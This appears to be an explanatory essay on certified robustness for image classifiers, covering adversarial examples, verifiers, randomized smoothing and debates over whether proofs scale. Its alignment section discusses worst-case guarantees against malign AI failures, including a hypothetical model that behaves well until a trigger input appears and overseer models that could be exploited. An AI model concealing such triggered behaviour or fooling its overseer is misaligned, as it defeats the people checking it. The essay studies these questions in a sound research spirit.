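# Certified Robustness: The Hope That Provable Defenses Would Scale, and What They Delivered

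## What a robustness certificate proves, and when it is meaningful

Research on certified robustness in machine learning tries to prove, for a given neural network and a given input, that no small change to the input will alter the network's answer. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The field grew from about 2017, when such proofs covered only very small networks and researchers began to hope they would one day cover networks in real use. These proofs establish less than the word "certified" suggests, which matters when judging how that hope turned out.

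### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They called the altered images adversarial examples. For every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Ordinary noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that standard deviation reduced it to zero.

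*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes can fool a classifier. It starts from the simplest classifier, one that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the most effective attack shifts every pixel by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then moves by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The limit per pixel stays fixed as images get larger, but the effect on the score grows with n. With 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.1 in size and ε = 0.1, the score moves by almost 8.

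Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Using a one-step version of it, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, they made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, compared with about 1% normally for that type of network.

### Threat models and balls

A claim that a network resists attack is meaningless unless it specifies what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats this specification, called the threat model, as part of the defense. A threat model normally sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and without one there is often no experiment that could refute the defense. Work on certificates usually assumes that the attacker aims to cause any wrong label and knows everything about the network, including its weights. The attacker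 may replace the input with any other point inside a *perturbation ball* around it, and this capability is the part of the threat model that varies.

A ball needs a measure of distance, and two are common. An image can be treated as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lets an attacker change every pixel by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so an ℓ2 ball lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives an example for images with brightness levels from 0 to 255, where an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. A 224 by 224 image has about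 50,000 pixels, so the last option changes 2% of them, each by about 3% of the brightness range.

Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the field. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, list the radii at which researchers usually compare results on them:

- MNIST holds small grey images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, in ten classes. The usual ℓ∞ radii are 0.1 and 0.3.
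- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The usual ℓ∞ radii are 2/255 and 8/255, that is, two and eight brightness levels.
- ImageNet holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The usual radii are 1/255 in ℓ∞ distance, and 1.0 or 2.0 in ℓ2 distance.

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others. They are reasonable there because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, and people can still read a digit after every pixel changes by 0.25. A meaningful ℓ∞ radius must stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform mid-grey, and no classifier can tell the pictures apart.

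### Testing and verification

Attacking a network and counting the failures is not enough to support a security claim, as Goodfellow and Papernot explained in 2017 in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. An engineer who finds n inputs that cause failure knows that *at least* n such inputs exist. This is a lower bound on failures, and a security claim needs an upper bound. The attacker is free to send inputs that nobody tested, and a network that withstands the one-step attack above may still fail under a slower and more careful search. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Verification is an argument that covers a whole range of inputs at once, including those that no one has tried.

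*Empirical robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. It can only overestimate the true robust accuracy, and a later attack may lower it. Accuracy established by proof can only underestimate the true figure, since a network may be robust at an input where the proof method fails. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides.

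### Certificates, and the methods that issue them

A *certificate* of radius ε at an input x is a proof that the network returns the same label for every input within distance ε of x. The *certified radius* at x is the largest ε for which the method used can prove this. The true distance to the nearest input with a different label may be much larger.

A classifier gives each class a score and returns the class with the highest score. The usual way to prove robustness is to subtract a rival class's score from the predicted class's score and find the smallest value this difference takes anywhere in the ball. If that minimum is above zero for every rival, every input in the ball gets the same label.

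For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score, the exact radius can be calculated with one formula. An ℓ∞ change of size ε can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by that sum. If 784 weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, the sum is 78.4, and an image with a score of 4 is safe up to a radius of about 0.05. For ℓ2 distance, the divisor is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

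A deep network allows no such formula. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete for the standard kind of network: nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable in the worst case as networks grow. Researchers therefore distinguish two properties of a *verifier*, the procedure that issues certificates. A *sound* verifier never certifies a false claim. A *complete* one also decides every true claim, given enough time, so when it refuses a certificate, an adversarial example really exists in the ball. Most practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a number that is guaranteed to lie below the true minimum gap. If even this pessimistic number is above zero, the proof goes through. If it isn't, either the network is fragile at that input or the bound was too loose, and the output doesn't reveal which. (Soundness on paper can also fail on a real computer, which rounds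 its numbers. Li and colleagues count this among the field's unsolved practical problems.)

A *deterministic* certificate is a proof in the ordinary sense, while a *probabilistic* one relies on random sampling and has a small chance of being false. The main example of the second kind is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this combined classifier rather than to the underlying network. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image to estimate how often the most common answer came up, and set the procedure so that it had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. This error can come only from an unrepresentative sample of noise; otherwise, the guarantee holds against every perturbation within the radius. Still, someone who issues 10,000 such certificates should allow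 for about ten false ones.

To compare methods, researchers report *certified accuracy* at a given radius, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier certifies at that radius. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and the verifier certifies 60 of those 80 and 5 of the 20 misclassified images. The certified accuracy is 60%. The certificates for the five misclassified images are still valid, and excluding them from the count requires knowing the correct labels.

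### What a certificate leaves open

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates do not yet amount to security because the correct labels are unknown outside the laboratory. A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest one that the model labels differently, but it does not show that the input's own label is correct. If an attacker changes a picture enough to reach a region where the wrong label is stable, the verifier will certify the adversarial example itself.

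In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that if a deployed system answers only when the verifier succeeds on the incoming input, and abstains otherwise, no input that gets an answer is an adversarial example. This is because the original picture lies within ε of the altered one, so it is inside the certified ball and the system gives both the same label.

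Both results are correct. The proof assumes that the attacker never moves an input farther than ε, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction cannot change under this assumption. (If the network was wrong about the original picture, it stays wrong.) But they deny that the operator of a real system can count on attackers keeping to that limit. They seem to be right, so a certificate protects a deployed system only as far as there is some separate reason to think attackers will stay within ε.

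The other gap is that certified accuracy on a test set proves something only about the balls around those test images, while future inputs will lie elsewhere. Goodfellow and Papernot note that no one can list in advance all the points near which a classifier should be constant. Mangal and colleagues address this statistically. If future inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, and small perturbations never change the true label, then certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on the network's accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard and rather cautious bound, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points for a test set of 10,000 images, and about 6 points for the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified. If there is time, a system can avoid relying on the sample by running the verifier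 on each input as it arrives.

### Five tests of a meaningful guarantee

A robustness certificate can be valid even when the classifier is useless. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "ostrich" has a valid certificate of unlimited radius on every input. A guarantee worth having should therefore pass five tests besides validity.

1. The model and task are realistic. Somebody would actually want to use this network for this job. Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and even ImageNet carry over to the data that practitioners have. The networks themselves can be a problem too: in 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, complete methods reached networks of about 100,000 activations at most, and only if the training had limited what those networks could express.

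2. The radius matters. The ball should take in the changes that a person would overlook or consider harmless. A bare number doesn't settle this. As Cullen and colleagues observe, a radius of 2 might enclose every other image in one dataset and not a single one in another. They add that certified balls are often so small that imperceptible adversarial changes remain possible outside them.

3. The network keeps its accuracy. This is the test that the ostrich classifier fails. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy that Li and colleagues could list in August 2022 was 40.06%. Ordinary networks scored above 90% on unaltered images, and the best networks without proofs held above 65% under strong attack. These are different networks, so the gap mixes looseness in the proofs with a real loss of ability.

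4. The proof covers the real threat. Small ℓp balls (the general name for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and their relatives) leave out rotated pictures and stickers on road signs. They also give the attacker control over every pixel, which many real attackers lack. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to tiny pixel changes is a minimum requirement for any security-critical use, and that nobody can write down "looks the same to a person" precisely enough to prove anything about it. That is a fair defense of the research. It doesn't help an operator whose attackers use stickers.

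5. The cost is affordable. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, against 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 noisy copies without a certificate. Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that took up to five minutes per input on a small network whose training had not prepared it for verification. An auditor with a fixed test set can wait that long, but a car approaching a junction can't.

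## The view that provable defenses would scale and end the contest with attackers

The first defenses against adversarial examples had no proofs, and most failed quickly. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network, stopped the attacks known in 2016 but not the stronger ones that followed. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) lists this among several such reversals. In another, from 2017, one group argued that adversarial examples were not a concern for self-driving cars under realistic rotation and scaling, and a second group then built examples that survived both. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) adds that a defense based on transforming each incoming image lasted five days, and that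 one team's attacks defeated seven defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference.

Wong and Kolter called this situation "untenable". They regarded the attackers as the de facto winners, because if fooling a classifier even once can be extremely harmful, a defender who is usually right still loses. They argued that the solution was a classifier with a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about it. At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They wanted defenses that succeed against all attacks within a certain class, including those nobody has invented yet.

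### From testing to proof

Goodfellow and Papernot made the broadest prediction in June 2017. They wrote that a guarantee of which inputs a model handles correctly was central to the future of machine learning under attack, and that "it will almost certainly be grounded in formal verification", meaning mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. Testing was enough to expose the weaknesses of networks in 2017, but Goodfellow and Papernot expected to need proofs once defenses improved.

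Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledged that this was far off. The first verifier for neural networks, from 2010, handled fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. A 2016 system scaled to ImageNet classifiers, but only by assuming that some neurons didn't matter for a given input, and an attacker who manipulated one of those neurons could escape detection. They also considered it possible that no verification system would ever exist, because it may be impossible for a model to be both fully robust and accurate. In that case, they hoped for partial methods closer to testing, such as fuzzing, in which engineers feed a program many strange inputs to try to make it fail. They therefore predicted only that if anyone obtains a real guarantee, it will come from formal verification.

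Raghunathan and colleagues gave a more technical reason to prefer proofs. The best defense without a proof was adversarial training, which attacks the network while it learns and trains it on the results. The loss that the attack finds inside the perturbation ball may be lower than the true worst loss, so adversarial training pushes down only a lower bound. That bound can fall because the network has become robust, or because the attack has become worse at finding the bad inputs. Several early defenses flattened the network's response at the training images but left sharp bends right beside them, so a one-step attack moved in a useless direction.

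Training on an upper bound avoids this problem. A loose bound raises the training loss, so training favors weights that keep the bound tight, and the network becomes easier to certify as it becomes more robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses an image of a handwritten eight to illustrate the danger of relying on attacks. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the network's answer within a radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a change within that radius that made the network answer two.

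Early results offered some encouragement. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the proven upper bound on error under attack was 35% in the first paper by Raghunathan and colleagues, 5.8% in Wong and Kolter's, and 2.23% in Gowal and colleagues'.

### Convex bounds and the road to ImageNet

Wong and Kolter's paper, first released in November 2017, contains the clearest forecast about scale. The standard network consists of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. When the network's input can be anything in a ball, the inputs to some neurons could be either positive or negative. An exact solver may have to examine both cases for each of these undecided neurons, which means up to about a billion combinations for only 30 neurons. Wong and Kolter replaced the bent line that forms each undecided neuron's graph with a triangle that contains it. This convex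 relaxation admits some combinations of values that no real input produces, but it gives a valid bound on the network's output with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

They thought solvers based on integer programming or satisfiability, the main exact methods, were "highly unlikely to ever scale" to problems like ImageNet. They thought their own method had "some chance of success even in large networks", because the computation it needs does not multiply with every added neuron. This is a modest comparison and does not promise that either approach will scale.

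The method still required a lot of computation. To bound each neuron, it needed a pass through the network for every input dimension, and more for every undecided neuron. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 input dimensions, and Wong and Kolter called the computation "completely infeasible" for domains like ImageNet. Even their MNIST network took about five hours to train, which was 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computation. They suggested several remedies, including random projections, which replace the separate passes with a small number of random combinations.

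That remedy worked within months. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) reports that ten random projections were enough to match the test error of exact-bound training on the same MNIST network. One pass through the training data took less than a minute and used under 700 megabytes of memory, while the earlier method had needed gigabytes of memory and hours of training. A reader in May 2018 must have seen the obstacle that Wong and Kolter put first as an engineering problem.

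Exact solvers were improving too. In November 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues cited one that had certified a moderately sized MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, using careful preprocessing to reduce the number of cases. This was far from ImageNet scale, but the gap between the two approaches was less clear than Wong and Kolter had implied.

Raghunathan and colleagues also wanted to certify what they called foreign networks, which nobody had trained with a particular verifier in mind. Existing relaxations gave poor bounds on these networks. The group's new relaxation treated neurons jointly, while the triangle method relaxes each one separately, and it gave meaningful guarantees on three foreign networks. If such bounds had kept improving, a company could have certified the models it already had.

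Wong and Kolter's other major caveat was that real attacks need not fit in a small ball. Specially made glasses, for example, had already fooled face recognition software. They wrote that much work remained to understand which changes classifiers *should* resist, and that the resulting sets of inputs would probably be much harder to handle mathematically than a ball.

### Specification-driven machine learning

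Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a wider ambition. They ended their October 2018 paper by calling it "an important step towards the vision of specification-driven ML". A *specification* is a precise statement of a property that a system should have. In ordinary training, developers show a network examples and hope that it behaves sensibly on everything else. In specification-driven ML, they would also write down required properties and train the network until it provably had them. The paper used robustness to small changes in the input as its test case.

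The paper's main reason for optimism was that crude bounds could be enough. Interval bound propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, and on an ordinary network these bounds are often very loose. Earlier researchers had concluded that better results would need tighter relaxations, which take more computation. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network on the crude bounds makes them fairly tight. Computing them takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, so the method could train much larger models.

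On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the network had a certified accuracy of about 6% at a radius of 1/255. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that this was far below the best ordinary networks, which got about 84% of unaltered images right, but stressed that nobody else had formally demonstrated any robustness of this kind on ImageNet.

Five months later, four of the same researchers wrote in a DeepMind post of 28 March, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), that "the next frontier" would be to learn geometric shapes that enclose a network's possible outputs more tightly. This is in slight tension with the October paper, which had shown that good results did not require tight relaxations. Both can be right if crude bounds are enough to start with and tighter ones would add further gains. The post did not settle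 the empirical question of whether tighter bounds help *training*.

Kohli and colleagues also hoped that AI would help verify AI systems. They expected that designing verification algorithms suited to each new system would become increasingly hard as systems grew more complex. If AI could take over part of that work, they wrote, "this process can be bootstrapped to scale". They wanted specifications beyond small pixel changes, such as consistency with the laws of physics, and public tools that any engineer could use. But they conceded that formal methods did not easily scale to modern deep learning, and that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely. They proposed that systems should learn specifications from partial human descriptions and feedback.

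Pushmeet Kohli, who led the DeepMind team, explained this optimism in a June 2019 interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He compared the task to describing a room. A room contains infinitely many points, but six planes (the walls, floor and ceiling) enclose them all. Similarly, a verifier can pass an enclosure through a network instead of individual points. Kohli thought networks should be easier to analyse this way than ordinary software, because they consist of simple, similar parts, while a conventional program mixes many kinds of operation.

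He also drew on the history of software. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, yet engineers now have good tools for proving that many programs do stop. Similarly, exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, but that might not prevent useful progress.

Even Kohli, one of the field's leading advocates, made no prediction of success. When Robert Wiblin asked whether it would be possible to verify the machine learning systems people want to use, Kohli called it a very hard problem that researchers could work towards. He considered it more critical to ask whether anyone could specify what to verify. Asked earlier how confident he was in the team's methods, he said only that a problem with an obvious answer would not be a good one for DeepMind.

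### Robustness through ordinary learning

In February 2019 Cohen and colleagues proposed to avoid analysing large networks. They wrote that it seemed computationally infeasible "to reason in any sophisticated way about the decision boundaries" of such a network. If they were right, the convex approach was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

Randomized smoothing gets around the difficulty because its certified radius depends only on the strength of the noise and on how often the network gives each answer to noisy copies of the image. The theorem holds for networks of any size or design. To get better certificates, a developer has to train a network that classifies noisy images well, which is ordinary supervised learning from labelled examples. Cohen and colleagues therefore wrote that smoothing "reduces the unsolved problem of adversarially robust classification" to supervised learning, where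 methods already worked comparatively well.

This is probably the most attractive form of the hope, because certified robustness would improve along with image recognition in general, without a breakthrough in verification. It fits Goodfellow and Papernot's forecast only loosely, since the guarantee combines a theorem with random sampling and proves nothing about the underlying network.

Cohen and colleagues stated their other expectations more cautiously. Gaussian noise gives certificates in ℓ2 distance, and they suspected that other noise distributions, some still unknown, might do the same for general ℓp balls. This had some support, since earlier work had used Laplace noise to prove a guarantee for ℓ1 distance, the sum of all the changes. They also thought that training a network directly for certified accuracy might work better than only adding noise to its training images. Larger images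 should also help. A 224 by 224 image stays recognizable under noise that ruins a 56 by 56 version, so developers can use stronger noise and certify a larger radius.

The drawback they emphasized was the reliance on sampling, since the certified radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. Even if a network gave the same answer to every possible input, certifying a radius of four times the noise level with 99.9% confidence would take about 100,000 samples. Attackers can also force the classifier to abstain by moving an image to a point where two answers are almost equally common.

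### Verification for AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, had another reason to want guarantees. Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, argued in February 2018 that good average performance is not enough, because a powerful system that fails badly might do irreversible damage before anyone could correct it. He considered the difficulty of controlling worst-case behaviour one of the most likely reasons alignment might prove impossible with existing kinds of machine learning.

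His hope covered a narrower class of failures than the image researchers had in mind. He was mainly interested in malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something harmful, rather than simple mistakes. He also assumed an overseer much smarter than the system in training, who could recognize a catastrophic output. He hoped to obtain this overseer through *amplification*, in which a person works with many copies of an already trusted model.

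One way to remove catastrophic failures is to train an adversary that searches for them. Christiano's objection was that some will always escape the search. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A thousand times more searching then uncovers only about ten more failures, and the outside world, which is far more complex than any training procedure, will run into others. (*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later post, nevertheless builds on his framework of a trained adversary in its search for "acceptability guarantees".)

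Verification would cover every input, but Christiano saw two problems with it, complexity and specification. On complexity, he thought the approach "not clearly doomed" if developers were free to train the model to be easy to verify, and if the property were easy enough that the model satisfied it with slack. For example, a system might be safe as long as some internal score stays below 10. If the score never exceeds 2, a crude upper bound of 8 is enough to prove the system safe, whereas a true maximum of 9.9 would require an almost exact calculation.

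Gowal and colleagues supported the first condition later that year, when their networks adapted to a crude verifier. The second is harder to judge from image benchmarks. Robustness on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 does not seem to be an easy property with slack, because networks trained to have it lose much of their accuracy. Low certified accuracy there would therefore be weak evidence against Christiano's argument.

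Specification worried him more, and at first sight it looked to him like an "unfixable deal-breaker". Nobody can define a catastrophe precisely enough for a verifier to use the definition. He offered three ways around this:

- Developers could use a model of the overseer as the specification. Because this model would not have to run after deployment, it could be very slow and careful, and verification would transfer its reliability to a faster system.
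- They could build up trusted models in stages. They would begin with a small range of questions or with weaker models, for which guarantees are more feasible, and use each verified model to construct the overseer for the next.
- They could do without a written specification. A complete proof of safety might list every possible input and show that each one is harmless, but the list would be impossibly long. Proof methods shorten it by giving an imaginary adversary extra moves that no real attacker has, much as the triangle in a convex relaxation includes values that no real input produces. If developers could extend a catastrophe detector to judge these extra moves, and could show that none is catastrophic, the real inputs would be safe too.

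Christiano found none of the three satisfactory on its own. He described himself as an outsider to these research areas and expected verification to give, at best, partial solutions to be combined with other methods.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the AI safety community often assumed robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable and general. The paper disputes this, partly because game-playing systems stronger than any human had proved highly vulnerable. Randomized smoothing was the only proposal that offered a mechanism by which more capable models would become more robust, because better classification under noise produces larger certificates.

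### Expectations that can be checked

These papers, posts and interviews forecast the direction of progress and which methods would get further, but none predicts a particular certified accuracy by a particular year. Testing each forecast therefore requires identifying what outcome would count against it.

| Date | Source | Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Goodfellow and Papernot | Robustness guarantees will rest on formal verification | Operators come to rely on guarantees of another kind |
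| November 2017 | Wong and Kolter | Convex bounds are much likelier than exact solvers to reach ImageNet | Exact solvers get there first, or neither method does |
| February 2018 | Christiano | Verification may work for easy properties if developers train models for it | It fails on large models even for properties with ample slack |
| October 2018 | Gowal and colleagues | Certified training leads towards machine learning driven by specifications | Certified training remains limited to small pixel changes |
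| February 2019 | Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing turns progress in ordinary learning into certified robustness, and other noise may cover other norms | Certified accuracy stalls while classifiers improve, or the radii for other norms are too small to matter |
| March 2019 | Kohli and colleagues | Progress will come from tighter bounds and from AI that helps with verification | Tighter bounds bring little gain, or AI tools leave the size of verifiable networks unchanged |

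The funders' expectations are harder to determine. Wong and Kolter acknowledge a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a grant to Jeremy Cohen from the Bosch Center for AI, an industrial laboratory. Neither paper gives the funder's reasons for supporting the work.

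## The view that certificates would not scale or would prove the wrong thing

The case against these forecasts rests on three independent premises, and supporters of certificates had a reply to each. Exact verification may require too much computation on large networks. It may be impossible to write down the property worth proving. And the property researchers do prove, that the label stays constant inside a small ball around an input, may have little to do with what real attackers try.

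### The cost of an exact answer

The main computational result comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who were building a verifier they thought promising. Their paper, *Reluplex*, studied networks of ReLU neurons. If a neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, the neuron behaves linearly, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly.

An undecided neuron leaves two linear problems to solve, one for each sign. A second splits each of those in two, so n undecided neurons produce up to 2ⁿ problems. With 300 undecided neurons, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

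A cleverer algorithm might skip most of these cases. To show that no algorithm is likely to do so every time, Katz and colleagues translated a hard problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses with three terms each. The goal is to set the variables so that every clause has at least one true term. No known method is fast on every such puzzle.

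The translated network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where the q's are the three terms. The result is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is, and a single ReLU neuron is enough to compute it. The network then adds up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network can reach this total would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. (Some extra neurons, with a condition on their outputs, rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. The proof therefore also works when inputs vary continuously from 0 to 1, a range that is itself an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5.)

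Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in the original proof in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. One flaw, according to an earlier version of that work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), was that the proof set no limit on how many digits an input that breaks the property might need. The repaired theorem is stronger than the original because it shows that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. NP-completeness describes the search for an input that breaks the property, and such an input is easy to check once found. A certificate has to establish that no such input exists, and nobody knows whether there is always a short proof of that.

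All of this concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues expected ordinary cases to be easier. Their algorithm, Reluplex, splits a neuron only after several attempts to settle it in other ways, and splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to decide the rest. They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three with a limit of four hours per problem. Harder properties took much longer. Reluplex proved one of them for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours, using 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. These networks have only five inputs, compared with about 150,000 for an ImageNet photograph.

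The hopeful reply is that developers can choose which networks they have to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks with two properties that make exact verification easier. The networks were sparse, meaning that most weights were zero, and stable, meaning that few neurons changed between positive and negative inside the ball, so fewer needed splitting. Sparsity alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and stability made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. That gain is modest compared with exponential growth. If every undecided neuron doubled the work, a 13-fold speedup would offset fewer than four more of them.

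Most researchers instead gave up exactness. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the field turned to more tractable bounds because the exact methods were combinatorial. The NP-completeness theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that can return "don't know", or to randomized smoothing, which never analyses the network. The first premise is therefore true only of exact verification on arbitrary networks. Whether inexact certificates can scale depends partly on how tight their bounds can be, and researchers later found a barrier to tightening convex relaxations. It also depends on memory and time, which for bound-propagation methods grow with the size of the network. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still considered these methods infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data.

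### The specification objection

A verifier can check only the properties it is given, and those can be wrong even for a small system. One property for the aircraft networks required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. The specification was wrong, because the behaviour turned out to be acceptable given the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

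In a comment on Paul Christiano's 2018 essay about worst-case guarantees, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah said he thought specification looked like a deal-breaker for verification unless other methods supplemented verification, because a central difficulty of AI safety is that nobody can write down what people want from an AI system. Christiano had already raised this problem and proposed three ways around it, some of which make more progress than others.

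Christiano first proposed using a slow, careful model of a human or AI overseer as the specification. Shah accepted that this could work in theory but expected it to take a lot of compute, because most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification. Christiano answered that if the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should need only somewhat more compute too. Shah granted this, but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio would get worse in more complex environments. Christiano replied that this need not hold if the property is easy and the task is hard, for example if even a random model has the property while the task takes up nearly all the model's capacity. Shah agreed that his worry was not a clear obstruction.

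Whether certification would scale is unsettled, but Christiano pointed out a more basic limit, which is that the proposal moves the problem to the model of the overseer. A proof that a fast system never does what the overseer model would reject is only as good as that model, which would presumably be a neural network with adversarial examples of its own. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises this concern about most alignment proposals, because they rely on helper systems to train or check the main one, and those helpers are likely to be exploitable.

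The second proposal, to build up trusted models in stages, helps with every stage except the first, because something has to be trustworthy before any verification begins. Christiano suggested starting from narrow questions, weaker models, or an explicit and simple core of reasoning that needs no human. He thought each was plausible but had not demonstrated any of them. A mistake could also spread. The FAR.AI paper notes that in a scheme of this type, where a model answers a question by asking copies of itself sub-questions, one adversarial answer could "infect" the rest.

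The third proposal goes furthest in avoiding a written specification, but it gives up the most. It allows an imaginary adversary extra moves and uses a catastrophe detector to judge the outcomes. Christiano acknowledged that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops this idea by letting the adversary describe an input on which the model would misbehave, without having to produce it. The post's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. No adversary could produce that input during training, though someone may publish the factors after the model is in use. An adversary could still propose "an input that contains the factors", and an overseer would estimate how the model would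 respond. For this to give a guarantee, the overseer must be well calibrated about inputs it cannot sample, and the model must be unable to fool it. The post presents these as conditions for success but doesn't show how to meet them.

Similar work continues at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. ARC describes a plan to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, using an estimator that withstands adversarial pressure, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. If the plan worked, it might be more useful than any certificate in the image literature. But the result would still be an estimate, and the specification objection to proofs would still stand.

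### Whether attackers stay inside the ball

The perturbation ball avoids the specification problem because "the label stays the same within distance ε" can be stated in one line. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledged the drawback in 2017, calling these neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". Researchers kept the balls small because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to the same class. The full region that should have the same label is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that is hard to specify.

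A year later, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, turned this into a systematic objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They classified attackers by what they can submit. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television without bothering viewers. A spammer composes an image from scratch around an advertisement, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The group also looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but found no compelling example.

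The usual example of an adversarial attack was a stop sign with tiny alterations that cause a self-driving car to misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones. They also considered ℓp distance a poor measure of what people notice. People barely notice when a picture shifts by one pixel, but for most images the change is large in any ℓp distance.

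Their simplest attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Any defense that raises the error rate on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier, and certified training usually does so for images.

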